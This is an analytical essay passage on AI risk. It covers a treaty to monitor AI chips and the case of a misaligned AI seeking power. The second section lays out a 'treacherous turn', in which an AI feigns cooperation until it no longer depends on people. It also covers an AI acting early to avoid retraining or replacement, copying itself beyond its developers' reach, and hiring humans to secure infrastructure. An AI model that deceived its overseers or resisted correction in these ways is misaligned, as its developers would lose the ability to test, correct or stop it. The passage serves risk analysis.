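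Under such a treaty, inspectors would already know where the chips were and how they were being used, so governments would not have to catch a project at the last moment. The treaty would also have to cover old chips. The 128 second-hand V100s that Cao and colleagues assembled have a combined rated speed of about 16 H100s, and the whole cluster would have cost $22,000 to build in March 2026. One such cluster poses little danger, but buyers could collect many before governments had counted all the chips.

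Better algorithms are a bigger problem, because if efficiency improved tenfold a year, then in two years a 10^24 FLOP run would achieve what takes 10^26 FLOP today. MIRI therefore also wants to ban research that advances toward superintelligence, though inspectors would find such a ban much harder to enforce. MIRI acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

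Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the United States and China trust each other enough to verify a mutual slowdown. Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat of sabotage could push the two countries toward inspections, since each would want proof that the other was complying. That could happen, but a country that feared attack might also hide its chips better.

### If the AI itself is misaligned

Besides the people who control a powerful AI, the AI itself might seek power if it were misaligned, meaning it had goals its developers did not intend. Open rebellion would be risky while it still needed people to run power plants, repair servers and make chips. People might shut it down, and even if they failed, its hardware would eventually stop working. It would therefore have good reason to appear cooperative until machines could do this work. Bostrom calls the later switch from apparent cooperation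 to rebellion a "treacherous turn".

Good conduct during that period is therefore weak evidence of good intentions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers think their AI has a 20 percent chance of being misaligned. A well-meaning AI would pass all their tests 99 percent of the time, and a patient misaligned one would pass 95 percent of the time. If the AI passes, the chance that it is misaligned falls only to about 19 percent. If a misaligned AI had no reason to hide and would pass only half the time, passing would lower the chance to about 11 percent.

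The AI's advice would also be hard to interpret. A misaligned AI might recommend robots, private power plants and a large stock of spare parts so that it could stop depending on people, but a loyal AI might recommend the same things to save the company money or protect it from an embargo. Developers would learn more from tests that do not rely on the AI's outward behavior, such as examining its internal computations, if they could make such tests reliable.

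Dependence would still give people time to run those tests and a way to stop the AI if they found something wrong, provided it had not copied itself to data centers they could not reach. But dependence does not guarantee that the AI would wait. An AI that expected its developers to retrain or replace it might act early, even with a poor chance of success, because it would lose its goals anyway if it waited. A threat to cut off its electricity could also lead it to act early.

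A misaligned AI might also gain power without becoming self-sufficient. It could pay people to keep the mines and power plants running, as companies do now, and most of those workers would have no way of knowing whose goals they were serving.
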